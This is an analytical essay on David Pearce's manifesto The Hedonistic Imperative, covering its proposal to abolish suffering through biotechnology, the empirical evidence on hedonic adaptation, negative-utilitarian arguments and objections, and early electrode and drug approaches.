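# David Pearce's The Hedonistic Imperative: the case for abolishing suffering

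## What the manifesto proposes and why it looks to biology

*The Hedonistic Imperative* is a manifesto that the British philosopher David Pearce self-published online in 1995. Pearce predicts that biotechnology will end suffering in every creature that can feel, and he argues that people ought to bring this about. By suffering he means any experience that feels bad, from torture and toothache to boredom, envy and mild disappointment. He calls the plan to end all such experiences the abolitionist project.

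Pearce wants to abolish suffering without leaving anyone numb or losing the guidance that pleasure and pain give to behaviour. People and animals would move between states that all feel good, but to different degrees, which he calls gradients of bliss. A burnt hand might lower someone's hedonic tone (how good or bad an experience feels) from ecstatic to merely delightful, and the drop would be reason enough to pull the hand away. He argues that guidance depends on sensitivity to changes, not on a creature's absolute position on the scale from agony to ecstasy. Suppose that experiences now range from −10 to +10 and that people choose whatever feels better. If 11 is added to every value, the range becomes +1 to +21. Every comparison between two options comes out as before, yet nothing feels bad. This shows only that the idea is coherent, and whether a brain could work this way is an empirical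 question. Pearce proposes to achieve it with drugs and, above all, genetic engineering.

Pearce was born in 1959 and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford without finishing the degree. In 1995 he set up BLTC Research, a network of websites on pharmacology, psychiatry and the future of the mind. In 1998 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, for people who think technology should help humans overcome their biological limits.

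Pearce credits Lewis Mancini with an earlier blueprint. In *Riley-Day Syndrome, brain stimulation and the genetic engineering of a world without pain* (1990), Mancini conjectured that a mind with only varying degrees of pleasure could do everything adaptive that a mind with both pleasure and pain does. He expected the genetic route to such a mind to take thousands of years, but thought engineers could develop a "brain pacemaker" to stimulate deep regions from outside the skull within a few years. He urged research on the pacemaker, whereas Pearce relied mainly on genetics. The paper appeared in *Medical Hypotheses*, a journal that published speculative work without peer review, and its main evidence is weak. People with Riley-Day syndrome have little or no sense of pain, but the disorder also damages the nerves that regulate the body and shortens lives, and people who feel little physical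 pain can still suffer emotionally.

### What would count as success

Pearce wants to abolish all unpleasant experience, however mild. In the current web abstract (BLTC Research, *The Hedonistic Imperative*), he gives the objective as a world in which "no experience falls below hedonic zero", the point at which an experience feels neither good nor bad. In an interview for the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary (Pearce and Joy, 2025, in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*), he included boredom, disappointment and the faintest twinge of regret among the things that have to go. The goal also covers other species. In a summary for a blog, Pearce (2009) guessed that the last unpleasant experience would be a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate.

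Rapturous descriptions of superhuman joy fill much of the manifesto, but that joy is an ambition beyond abolishing suffering. In *The Abolitionist Project*, a talk he gave at Oxford, Pearce (2007) said that maximising happiness lacks the moral urgency of abolishing suffering. A world of mild, unbroken contentment would meet the more urgent goal.

One objection is that if everyone lived between +1 and +21, the less good states might come to feel bad, so that a day at +2 would be the new misery. Pearce replies that someone who must choose between two painful options does not enjoy the lesser one, and by the same reasoning, someone who gets the lesser of two delights is not in pain. In reply to a related objection, he adds that some people endure lifelong depression or pain and are never happy, and it would be cruel to tell them that they do not really suffer because they have nothing to contrast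 it with.

This argument from symmetry works against the view that good and bad feeling are purely relative, but it works less well against a more modest worry. In people as they are now, falling short of a high expectation causes disappointment, which is unpleasant even when the thing obtained is pleasant. The redesigned brain must register the shortfall without producing the disappointment, and no argument about symmetry can show that it will. Pearce himself also describes the border between good and bad feeling as an "ill-defined cross-over point", which is awkward for a plan that depends on where that border lies.

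### The text and its versions

The Hedonistic Imperative has an introduction and four chapters: How?, Why?, When? and Objections. The second chapter makes the ethical case, which rests on negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is the only moral aim or takes priority over the others. Pearce tells readers they can safely skip this chapter. He admits that the science is a "hand-waving, cross-disciplinary romp" and asks readers not to hold the faults of his blueprint against the goal. That is a fair request, but it means the blueprint cannot support his claim that the goal is technically feasible.

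Quoting the manifesto as a 1995 document calls for some care, because parts of its main text seem to be later. In the PDF that now circulates, with the copyright dates 1995 and 2015, Pearce states that only the replies to objections were written after 1995. But the third chapter mentions "our 30,000 plus genes", a figure that became current with the draft human genome of 2001; in the mid-1990s biologists usually guessed far higher. A few pages later, he expects the genome to be mapped "within the next few years", which does seem to fit 1995. In the first chapter he reports that depressed people have over 40 per cent less tissue in one part of the prefrontal cortex, which looks like a result that Wayne Drevets and colleagues published in 1997.

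The abstract has changed as well. Boing Boing's *A post-suffering manifesto* (2002), a short blog post, reproduces a version in which "a different sort of neural architecture" replaces pain and malaise. In the PDF, the same sentence also specifies a motivational system of heritable gradients of bliss, which is the manifesto's central idea. The blogger may have trimmed the sentence, or Pearce may equally have added the clause later. The current web abstract adds genome editing and AI-assisted drug discovery, and describes the project as "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible". On another web page, BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, under the heading "Heaven on Earth?", Pearce dates the last unpleasant experience a thousand years earlier than he does in the PDF. The general argument can reasonably be dated to 1995, but dating a particular sentence, especially one about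 genes or brain regions, requires an archived copy.

### Why Pearce does not trust better circumstances

Pearce often compares his project with anaesthesia. Two hundred years ago, banishing physical pain from most people's lives would have seemed absurd, and some doctors thought pain worth keeping. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* cites Charles Meigs, a professor of obstetrics in nineteenth-century Philadelphia, who held that labour pains were desirable and healthy. The comparison proves little about mental pain, but it explains why Pearce looks to biology. Surgery stopped hurting because chemists found substances that act on the nervous system, not because surgeons became kinder.

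Pearce traces bad feelings to natural selection, which favours whatever gets genes into the next generation. An anxious animal that flees from ten harmless noises and one leopard will leave more young than a calm one that ignores all eleven, even though it suffers more. Restless animals will also outbreed one that stays content after a single meal. Pearce concludes that sadness, anxiety and discontent often help genes spread while harming the creature that carries them.

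This restlessness is called the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of mood to drift back towards its usual level after good or bad events. Pearce takes the phrase from the psychologist Michael Eysenck, though Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell had used it in 1971. He pictures a thermostat in the brain that uses negative feedback to return each person to a partly inherited level, the hedonic set-point. He writes that lottery winners, newly-weds and footballers who score three goals in a cup final all learn this, and that most people would be periodically bored or depressed even in a recreated Garden of Eden.

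The evolutionary part of this is fairly standard, but Pearce overreaches in adding that suffering has tended to get "inexorably worse" over the aeons. He offers no measurement, and selection would not favor pain so severe that it stops a wounded animal from running. A working hedonic treadmill would also bring people back up from misery, so it would protect them as well as limit their happiness.

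Pearce holds that environmental reform "of any conceivable kind" will fail to overturn the hedonic treadmill. He uses the term "Peripheralism" for every attempt to make people happy by changing their surroundings instead of the brain that responds to them. In *The Abolitionist Project* he extends this claim to eternal youth, unlimited wealth and superintelligence. He sees no evidence that people who had all of these, but no changes to the brain's reward pathways, would on average feel significantly better than their hunter-gatherer ancestors did.

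Pearce's most vivid case is virtual reality software so good that anyone can live in any world, with any body and any company, at almost no cost. Every wish that depends on circumstances comes true. He predicts that expectations would rise to match, that boredom and angst would return, and that this final failure would persuade people to turn to biology. The example illustrates the hedonic treadmill well, but it is circular as evidence because the prediction already assumes the treadmill. Pearce partly recognizes another flaw when he allows that the unreality of one's companions might spoil the pleasure. If it did, people in the perfect simulation would be unhappy because they still lacked something they wanted, real friends, and we could learn nothing from their unhappiness about people who had them.

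### How far people really adapt

A 1978 paper by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman did much to make the treadmill famous. They interviewed 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls, and asked them to rate their happiness from 0 to 5.

| Group | Number | Past happiness | Present happiness | Expected happiness | Everyday pleasures |
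|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 22 | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Paralysed accident victims | 29 | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The winners were not reliably happier than the controls, and they took less pleasure in ordinary things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast. This fits Pearce's argument, but the results for the accident victims do not. They were clearly less happy than the controls, although they rated their happiness above the middle of the scale, which surprised many readers. Brickman and his colleagues also could not show that anyone had returned to an earlier level of happiness, because they interviewed each person only once and relied on people's memories of how happy they had been before.

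Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, give better evidence. In 2007 Richard Lucas used two of them to study people who became disabled. He followed 679 in Germany, for about seven years on either side of the onset, and 272 in Britain. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered little afterwards. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, who analysed British data in 2008, estimated a larger recovery, of about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one.

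Pearce told an audience in 2007 that, six months after an accident causing quadriplegia, people are typically no more or less unhappy than before. These findings do not support him. Roxane Silver's 1982 doctoral research comes closest to doing so. In it, people with spinal injuries reported more happiness than distress about two months after the accident. But many people feel more happiness than distress to begin with, so those she studied could still have been less happy than before they were injured.

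Losing a job also has a lasting effect on satisfaction. In a 2004 study that followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years, Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Ed Diener found that people who lost their jobs moved back towards their old level of satisfaction but, on average, did not fully reach it, even after they found work again. Diener, Lucas and Christie Scollon concluded in 2006 that psychologists had to revise the treadmill theory because set-points differ between people and can change, and because some people adapt to an event while others do not.

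The evidence on money supports Pearce best. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after their wins and reported in 2020 that large prizes had raised life satisfaction, with no sign that the effect faded. The effects on happiness and mental health, which are closer to what Pearce means by hedonic tone, were smaller and not statistically significant. He could fairly object that most of this research measures how people judge their lives rather than how they feel from hour to hour, but the same objection would rule out much of the evidence that supports him.

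Pearce offers suicide rates as an objective sign that progress has not made people feel better. They are a poor gauge of mood because they also depend on access to lethal means. The British rate, for example, fell in the 1960s and early 1970s as suppliers replaced poisonous coal gas with natural gas.

### What a heritable set-point implies

Pearce is right that genes influence how happy people are. Researchers estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half as much of the genetic variation. Meike Bartels pooled such studies in 2015 and estimated a heritability of 36 per cent for well-being and 32 per cent for satisfaction with life. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen had argued in 1996 that the part of a person's happiness that persists over years is about 80 per cent heritable. Genome searches find many variants with tiny effects. In 2019, Bart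 Baselmans and colleagues combined some 2.4 million observations and reported 304 separate signals for a cluster of traits that includes life satisfaction, neuroticism and depressive symptoms.

What does not follow is that circumstances are powerless. Heritability is a ratio:

*h*² = (variance due to genetic differences) ÷ (total variance)

Both quantities describe how people in one population differ under the conditions they live in, not the population's average or what would happen under other conditions. Lykken and Tellegen suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller, a remark Lykken came to regret. Height is a good example of the mistake, because it is far more heritable than happiness, yet the average height of European men rose by about 11 centimetres between the generations born in the 1870s and the 1970s, with better food and less disease.

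A rare misfortune can also be devastating yet account for little of the variance in well-being. If 2 per cent of a population has a disability that lowers well-being by one standard deviation, the disability accounts for 0.02 × 0.98 × 1², or about 2 per cent, of the total variance. Genes also often work through circumstances, for instance by making someone prone to a treatable illness.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that circumstances matter. Average ratings of life on a scale from 0 to 10 range from below 2 in Afghanistan to above 7 in Finland. John Helliwell and colleagues found in the *World Happiness Report* of 2018 that immigrants' ratings come close to those of people born in the country they have moved to, which is hard to explain if ratings depend mostly on an inherited ceiling.

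Pearce does not need the strong version of his premise. Because his criterion is so strict, he needs only the claim that no arrangement of circumstances will remove every bad feeling. No known society comes close to being a counterexample, since even in Finland people grieve and get bored. But this weaker claim gives no reason to think reform is futile. If disability and unemployment lower well-being for years, then preventing them or easing their effects would reduce suffering by Pearce's own measure, long before gene editing could.

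## The arguments that suffering ought to be abolished

Pearce argues that people ought to abolish every bad feeling, however faint. This is harder to show than that agony is terrible, which almost everyone accepts. In the second chapter of his manifesto, hosted on his website HedWeb, he argues first from what people already want and then from ethics, supporting the ethical argument with a theory of value. In 2007 he made a further case to people who are not utilitarians.

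### From wanting happiness to changing the brain

The argument from rationality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People mostly act to gain pleasant feelings and avoid unpleasant ones, a claim known as psychological hedonism.
2. Changing their circumstances will not make good feelings last, because of the hedonic treadmill, but changing their brains will.
3. It is rational to take the most effective means to one's ends.
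4. So, unless morality forbids it, people should change the brain directly.

Pearce's evidence for psychological hedonism is introspection. He has never noticed himself choosing one option when the thought of the other was clearly more satisfying, and he assumes other people are like him. He admits this makes the argument look "extremely weak", since people often invent reasons for what they do and much behaviour is automatic.

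Even if Pearce's report is accurate, it does not support the premise. Suppose a mother whose child is missing could take a pill that would make her blissfully certain the child was safe, and she would stop searching. Most mothers would refuse, because the thought of abandoning the child is horrible. Her refusal fits Pearce's report, since she picks the option that is less unpleasant to think about. But it goes against the kind of psychological hedonism his conclusion requires, because she turns down the better feelings. Pearce explains self-sacrifice in the same way, saying that someone dies for their family because the image of doing so satisfies them more than the image of living on. In that case the person wants their family to be safe, and better reward pathways would not provide that.

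Similarly, 72 per cent of respondents to a British poll reported in Philosophy Now said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. They might choose differently if offered a real drug, but the result gives little reason to think that they want only good feelings.

Critics also call psychological hedonism empty, because its defenders can say of any action that the person must have found it more satisfying. Pearce replies that the theory could have turned out to be false. People might have tired of having their pleasure centres stimulated, and heroin might have had no hold on the high-minded. Or physical laws might have moved human bodies while feelings were "along for the ride", so that people found themselves heading for whatever they dreaded.

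The heroin example shows that a drug can take over someone's motives, but it doesn't show that every motive is a desire for pleasure. It may even count against Pearce, since Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued in 1993 that addiction makes people want a drug more without making them like it more. Pearce himself, in a later reply to objections on HedWeb, distinguishes a dopamine system for wanting from an opioid system for liking. With the example of the drifting bodies, he comes close to conceding the charge. In his sense of the word, a body that moves regardless of its owner's feelings is not acting, and if he excludes every possible counterexample this way, no action could refute his theory.

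Pearce mostly retreats to a rule of thumb. People spend much of their time trying to be happy, and even a goal they pursue only sometimes is worth pursuing efficiently, so most people have a reason to welcome a better mood. But this makes happiness one goal among several, alongside knowing the truth or bringing up children, and Pearce can no longer say that only moral considerations could count against his programme.

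Another problem is that even a perfect version of the argument would give each person a reason to alter their own brain, but no reason to care about a stranger or a fish. *If Psychological Hedonism Is True*, an unsigned reply on the website utilitarian.org, tries to supply that reason using the philosopher Richard Brandt's idea that a rational choice is one made with a vivid understanding of the alternatives. It argues that nobody who vividly understood their own future agony could choose it, and that nobody who understood other people's agony as vividly could choose that either. Citing Derek Parfit, it attributes people's habit of putting their own future first to a false belief about personal identity.

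The problem with this reply is that it counts people as truly understanding suffering only while they are suffering. By that standard, nobody understands a stranger's pain, and the conclusion applies only to an imaginary mind that feels everybody's pain. In the ordinary sense of "understand", a torturer may understand his victim's pain very well and enjoy it. Parfit's view does not settle the matter either, because he argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which people have with their own future selves and not with strangers.

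### Negative utilitarianism and the end of the world

The ethical argument covers everyone from the start:

1. No amount of happiness can make up for suffering.
2. So the only moral aim is to reduce suffering.
3. Only biotechnology can end suffering altogether.
4. So people ought to use biotechnology to end it.

To support the claim about happiness, Pearce argues that no amount of happiness enjoyed by others could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. *Why Not To Be Negative*, another unsigned reply on utilitarian.org, points out that the example shows at most that *some* suffering is too terrible for happiness to outweigh, and does not show this about a stubbed toe. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), adds that the word "justify" is misleading because it suggests that the atrocity was a deliberate means to the happiness, which would be repugnant even if the happiness outweighed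 the suffering.

Ord, a moral philosopher, distinguishes four versions of negative utilitarianism and objects to each.

| Version | What it holds | Ord's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts. | It does not care if a joyful utopia loses nearly all its joy, provided nobody suffers. |
| Lexical | Happiness counts too, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering. | It would give up the utopia's joy to prevent one prick from a rose thorn. |
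| Lexical threshold | Some amount of suffering is too great for any happiness to outweigh. | Somewhere on a scale of barely different pains, badness must jump infinitely. |
| Weak | Both count, but suffering counts for more. | It can forbid a trade-off that would make everyone better off. |

One objection to the idea of a threshold, beyond which no amount of happiness can outweigh a pain, starts from a series of pains running from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is at most *k* times as bad as the one below it, then over *n* steps the agony is at most *k*ⁿ times as bad as the pinprick, which is a finite number, however large. So if some happiness outweighs a pinprick, and happiness can increase without limit, then enough happiness outweighs the agony. A defender of the threshold can reply that pain does become different in kind at some point,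 perhaps where the sufferer would accept no reward for going on. This reply is reasonable for torture, but it doesn't support abolishing mild regret.

Ord took Pearce to believe in a threshold, but Pearce now describes himself differently. In May 2025 the interviewer William Joy called him a "lexical" negative utilitarian, and Pearce accepted the label, saying he had learned it only from Wikipedia. He explained that happiness serves as a tiebreaker between equal amounts of suffering. But he then said that preventing and abolishing experience below hedonic zero is "all that ethically matters", which is the absolute version of negative utilitarianism and leaves no role for a tiebreaker.

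Either way, Pearce has to justify what his view implies about the rose thorn or the joyless utopia. In *The Pinprick Argument* (BLTC Research, 2005), he granted that sacrificing the world to avert a pinprick violates our deepest intuitions and that exempting trivial pains looks ad hoc. He replies that natural selection shaped moral intuitions to spread genes, not to find the truth, but that is also a reason to distrust the intuition about Auschwitz.

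A case devised by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson raises a further problem for minimising total suffering. In one outcome, everyone enjoys a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so a theory that simply minimises the total implies that the torture outcome is better. In a reply to Gustafsson, the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, argues that classical utilitarianism, on which people should maximise happiness minus suffering, is open to worse counterexamples. The Center favours giving overriding importance to extreme suffering. This view is more plausible than Pearce's, but it shifts attention away from the mild discontents he wants to abolish.

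The best-known objection to Pearce's ethic comes from R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which predates the manifesto. Karl Popper had proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that we aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness, though only as a rule for public policy. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Since everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, the principle would give the ruler a duty to use the weapon, which Smart thought plainly wicked. Pearce concedes in the manifesto that his ethic would require ending the world if nothing else could end the suffering in it.

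He denies that this matters in practice. In *The Pinprick Argument* he says that nobody could plan such a thing painlessly, that even contemplating it would cause distress, and that negative utilitarians should oppose a plan that is bound to fail. The point about distress is weak, because Pearce expects suffering to last for centuries and a few years of dread would be small by comparison. Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, collects better replies: if only humans died, nobody would be left to help wild animals, and if all sentient life died, it might evolve again. These are good reasons not to look for Smart's weapon, but they do not explain why using it would be wrong if it worked.

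Knutsson's main defence is that classical utilitarianism would approve of killing everyone in a paradise if slightly happier beings took their place, so classical utilitarians cannot cite Smart's ruler in favour of their own theory. That seems right, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that killing people violates their rights. Pearce also cannot accept all of Knutsson's view, because he hopes to fill the world with experiences that are better than neutral, and Knutsson denies that there are any.

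### Where the two kinds of utilitarian would part

Pearce avoids the dispute by arguing that both kinds of utilitarian would back the same programme. Classical utilitarians want bliss for its own sake, while negative utilitarians, he said in 2025, want it to rule out even the faintest regret that life is not more wonderful. But a negative utilitarian would be satisfied with beings who lived at a steady hedonic level of +1 and were incapable of regret, so negative utilitarianism supports ending suffering but gives no reason to go on to rapture.

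Classical and negative utilitarians would also disagree on the way to abolishing suffering. Suppose a health service can raise the wellbeing of ten people from −2 to 0 or of ten others from +1 to +5. The first option removes 20 units of suffering, and the second adds 40 units of happiness. A negative utilitarian would choose the first, while a classical utilitarian would choose the second. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a joyful city depends on the torment of one child. Pearce says that negative utilitarians would always walk away. Classical utilitarians would have to keep the city going if it were happy enough and nothing better were possible.

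Once suffering had ended, negative utilitarians would have nothing left to do, but classical utilitarians would still have to keep increasing total happiness. On HedWeb Pearce accepts that classical utilitarianism leads to constant maximum bliss throughout the cosmos, because any dip would reduce the total. At the extreme, classical utilitarians would convert all the matter they could reach into "utilitronium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure, and destroy a happy civilisation in the process. Pearce considers it an advantage of negative utilitarianism that it doesn't require this. The shared programme is therefore narrower than he suggests, since it includes abolishing suffering but not the order in which to help people or what should come afterwards.

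### Value as a property of experience

Pearce also wants to show that his ethics is more than personal opinion. His theory of value runs as follows:

1. Experiences that people find valuable have a distinctive felt quality.
2. This quality belongs to certain states of the brain, as the felt quality of redness does.
3. Brain states are part of the natural world, so value is an objective part of it too.
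4. Biotechnology can multiply the states that have this quality and remove those with the opposite quality, and so make the world objectively better.

Pearce holds that value, like redness, is in experience and is still a matter of fact. People see red in dreams, or in the dark when an electrode stimulates the right part of the cortex, although nothing in front of them is red. It is a fact that they are having that experience, and they can report it truly or falsely.

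Pearce considers the objection that his theory seems to make the persecution of Jews valuable, since Hitler apparently found it morally valuable. He answers with a fable about sleepers who never wake and whose bodies act out their dreams. Each sleeper knows only the images in their own brain. A sleeper like Hitler fights demons that are truly horrible *as experiences*, but he places the horror outside himself, and his body kills real people. On Pearce's account, Hitler's feelings of evil accurately described his own inner world, but he was mistaken about where the evil came from. Pearce locates the wrong in the effect on the victims. He also holds that Hitler's judgements did not contradict the victims' judgements, because they described different inner worlds.

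Pearce acknowledges that this argument fails if Hitler's thoughts were really about Jewish people in the outside world, but he does not address what follows if it succeeds. If people's value judgements concern only images in their own heads, then so does Pearce's judgement that a stranger's agony is bad. He could not contradict someone who was indifferent to that agony, because the two would be describing different brains. An ethic of universal compassion requires thoughts about other minds, which the fable rules out.

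Another objection is that Pearce confuses "valued" with "valuable", since people value many things that are not worth valuing. He replies that nobody can sensibly ask whether an experience that feels really painful is really painful, and that value works the same way. But "painful" describes how something feels, while "valuable" normally means that there is reason to want or promote it. An insight can feel significant without being significant. William James recorded that nitrous oxide gave him a sense of profound insight, but that what he wrote down under its influence looked like nonsense afterwards.

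The theory is more convincing about pain, because it is hard to feel agony and think its badness is a matter of taste. Pearce relied on such cases in 2025, when he called agony and despair "self-intimatingly bad". At the end of the chapter, however, he allows that felt values may be "glorified tickles", which exist and make people want to act but impose no duties.

The theory is also hard to reconcile with Pearce's negative utilitarianism. If bliss is valuable in itself, as red experience is red, then more bliss makes the world better. Yet in the same chapter he writes that negative utilitarianism attaches no inherent moral value to pleasure. He could reply that pleasure has non-moral value, which nobody has a duty to produce. But then the existence of a felt quality is not enough to create a duty, and he needs a separate reason why felt badness creates one. Perhaps suffering includes a need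 for relief, while nobody suffers from the absence of a pleasure they never wanted. This is plausible, but the comparison with redness does not support it.

### The case for people who are not utilitarians

In *The Abolitionist Project* Pearce tries to do without most of this theory. He starts from the urgency of pain. Someone who has just trapped a hand in a door does not want to hear about the finer things in life, and someone distraught over a love affair does not care that it is a beautiful day. While it lasts, severe distress takes priority over everything else. He then generalises:

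1. If my hand is on a hot stove, my agony moves me to pull it away, whatever logic says about deriving an "ought" from an "is".
2. Science finds nothing special about me or about the present moment.
3. So if it is wrong for me to be in agony, it is wrong for anyone, anywhere.

My agony moves me to try to stop it, but that doesn't show that it is *wrong*. Most people will grant that it is also bad. It is harder to move from a claim about my agony to one about anyone's. An egoist can agree that nobody is special and still hold that each person's agony gives only that person a reason to act. This rule applies to everybody equally, yet under it nobody has to help anyone else. Physics cannot refute the rule, because a physical description of the world includes neither wrongness nor "me".

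Pearce adds that selfish genes created the illusion that one's own pain matters more. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek (2016) defend a similar argument against critics including Roger Crisp and Parfit. They argue that evolution explains away the appeal of egoism better than it explains away universal benevolence. That may weaken the egoist's confidence, but evolution also explains why people recoil from pain. A defender of the argument therefore has to show why an evolutionary explanation discredits the belief that one's own agony matters more but not the belief that agony is bad.

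Most readers are not egoists, though, and for them the argument makes a strong case for relieving agony wherever people can. It gives much less support to the rest of Pearce's programme. People don't put everything else aside to relieve a twinge of regret, so the priority they give to extreme pain cannot show that mild disappointment should be abolished too.

Pearce tells Buddhists that they already share his aim and should welcome any technology that achieves it. He adds that people could lose the suffering without extinguishing desire. But many Buddhists regard craving as the root of suffering and attachment to pleasure as part of the problem, so they would see a civilisation of ever-greater delights as a misunderstanding. He tells believers in a merciful God that it would be blasphemous to suppose God's benevolence is narrower than ours. That does not answer those who think God permits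 suffering for a purpose.

Pearce's proposal would let pluralists, who hold that friendship, art and justice matter as well as feeling good, keep their values and pursue them in a better mood. Nick Bostrom put it more cautiously, telling Philosophy Now that one need not think all suffering is bad to see that a huge amount of it is unnecessary and worth removing. A pluralist can accept Bostrom's claim without accepting Pearce's goal of abolishing all suffering.

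### Character, authenticity and *Brave New World*

Many people think that suffering builds character. In *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), the psychologist Brock Bastian argues against Pearce by name that intense lows as well as highs give life meaning, and that people have to reach the extremes to discover what they can cope with. Some evidence supports him. In 2010 Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Silver reported that Americans who had lived through some adversity had better mental health than those who had lived through a great deal or none. But the study could not show that adversity was the cause, and much of the apparent benefit was that people coped better with later adversity, which would matter less in a world without suffering.

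Pearce responds to the claim that suffering makes people stronger by arguing that good moods make people more robust, while long periods of low mood produce helplessness and despair. This answers the claim as a general rule, but it does not answer people who value having come through a hardship for its own sake. They can reasonably want to keep their own memories of it, but that hardly entitles them to want hardship for others, some of whom it will break.

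Bastian also describes an experiment at Ohio State University in which 167 students took either paracetamol or a placebo and rated forty pictures. Those who took the painkiller reacted less strongly to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. He infers that reducing pain is likely to reduce pleasure too. But the experiment tested one drug that narrows the range of feeling, whereas Pearce proposes to move the range upwards. Bastian adds that people who pursue happiness directly tend to miss it, but this hardly applies to someone born cheerful, who would not need to pursue it.

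Authenticity raises a deeper problem. Pearce says that someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could keep that preference at a much higher hedonic tone. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) likewise argues that raising the set-point seems to preserve most of a person's values and memories, whereas becoming utilitronium seems to destroy the self. But emotions do more than rank options. If a father's mood fell from ecstatic to delightful when his daughter died, he would still prefer her to be alive, but many people would say he was not grieving. Pearce promises that people can keep all their values, but someone who thinks love makes grief fitting cannot do so and accept this change.

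He also wants some of people's values to change. In 2007 he said he would personally prefer human preferences to be radically rewritten, because evolution has left people with so many nasty ones. In 2025 he called the picture of unchanged values and better moods "the homely story I tell a conservative audience". Readers who accept the plan because of that story are agreeing to much less than he hopes for.

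In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), citizens take a drug called soma whenever they feel bad, and their lives are shallow. Pearce replies that soma is a poor drug, and that stimulants already show that chemical happiness need not make people passive. On HedWeb he complains that critics mistake his plan for drugged contentment or for a rat endlessly pressing a lever for pleasure. This is a fair reply to the charge of dullness, since gradients of bliss would leave people with reasons to prefer one thing to another.

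Huxley was also writing about power, since his rulers use pleasure to stop people from minding how they are governed. Pearce told Philosophy Now that extremely happy people are harder to dominate, and he cited subordinate rats that stopped giving way to others after receiving Prozac. This is weak evidence about how citizens would behave if their government could adjust their moods. Under Pearce's scheme, injustice would have to lower people's mood enough to make them resist without making them suffer, and a ruler who controlled the settings would have a strong incentive to make the drop too small to provoke resistance.

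## How suffering would be removed from human beings

In *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce considers three ways to end human suffering: electrodes, drugs and genetic engineering. He takes them in order of how likely people are to accept them, starting with the least likely. He favours genetic engineering but expects people to need drugs in the meantime.

### Electrodes

Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward areas through implanted electrodes. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a small current into certain parts of their own brains. Olds later found that some rats pressed the lever about 2,000 times an hour for a whole day. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press for food or current, and some chose the current so often that they starved.

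Pearce infers that pleasure need not fade, since stimulation is "just as rewarding after two days as it is after two minutes". But steady pressing shows only that a rat keeps working for the current, not how the current feels. A human case strengthens this doubt. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose thalamic electrode, implanted to relieve chronic pain, also gave her erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back. Electrodes have also done little for depression under controlled conditions. In a 2015 trial by Darin Dougherty and colleagues, 30 people with severe depression had electrodes implanted near the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. After 16 weeks, those receiving current had improved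 no more than those whose devices were off.

Pearce also uses the rat to answer the objection that happiness is possible only by contrast with misery, since the rat doesn't need to feel bad in order to enjoy feeling good. Euphoric mania is better evidence, because people in that state can say how they feel, and their elation doesn't seem to depend on remembering anything bad. He adds that people who never suffer may be unable to imagine suffering, and he thinks they will be better off that way. But this inability could make them worse at noticing suffering in others. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found that 12 people born without a sense of pain tended to underestimate other people's injuries when they could not see or hear the victim's reaction.

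Pearce would let people choose wireheading but rejects it as a general plan. Someone who feels the same bliss whatever happens has no way to tell good events from bad ones. Wireheads would also not want to raise children, so people who refused the electrodes would soon outnumber them. He speculates that robots might one day do all the work while people enjoy uniform bliss, but he thinks keeping people intelligent and responsive is more prudent.

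### Drugs

Pearce's favorite precedent is iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug of the early 1950s. It blocks monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, which carry signals between nerve cells. In his account, veterans in an American sanatorium became exceptionally happy after a few weeks on the drug, though most had not been depressed. He says their happiness was more than relief at getting better and did not wear off.

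Medical histories support only part of this. The famous reports came from Sea View, a public hospital in New York City, where Irving Selikoff and Edward Robitzek gave iproniazid and a related drug, isoniazid, to people with severe tuberculosis. The patients became lively and ravenous, and press photographs showed them dancing. But they were recovering, and nobody compared their mood with that of a placebo group, so Pearce has no good basis for ruling out relief as the cause. Doctors in Paris and Cincinnati soon reported that isoniazid also helped depressed people, although it barely affects monoamine oxidase. Iproniazid did turn out to treat depression, but it damaged some patients' livers, and its manufacturer withdrew it from the American market in 1961.

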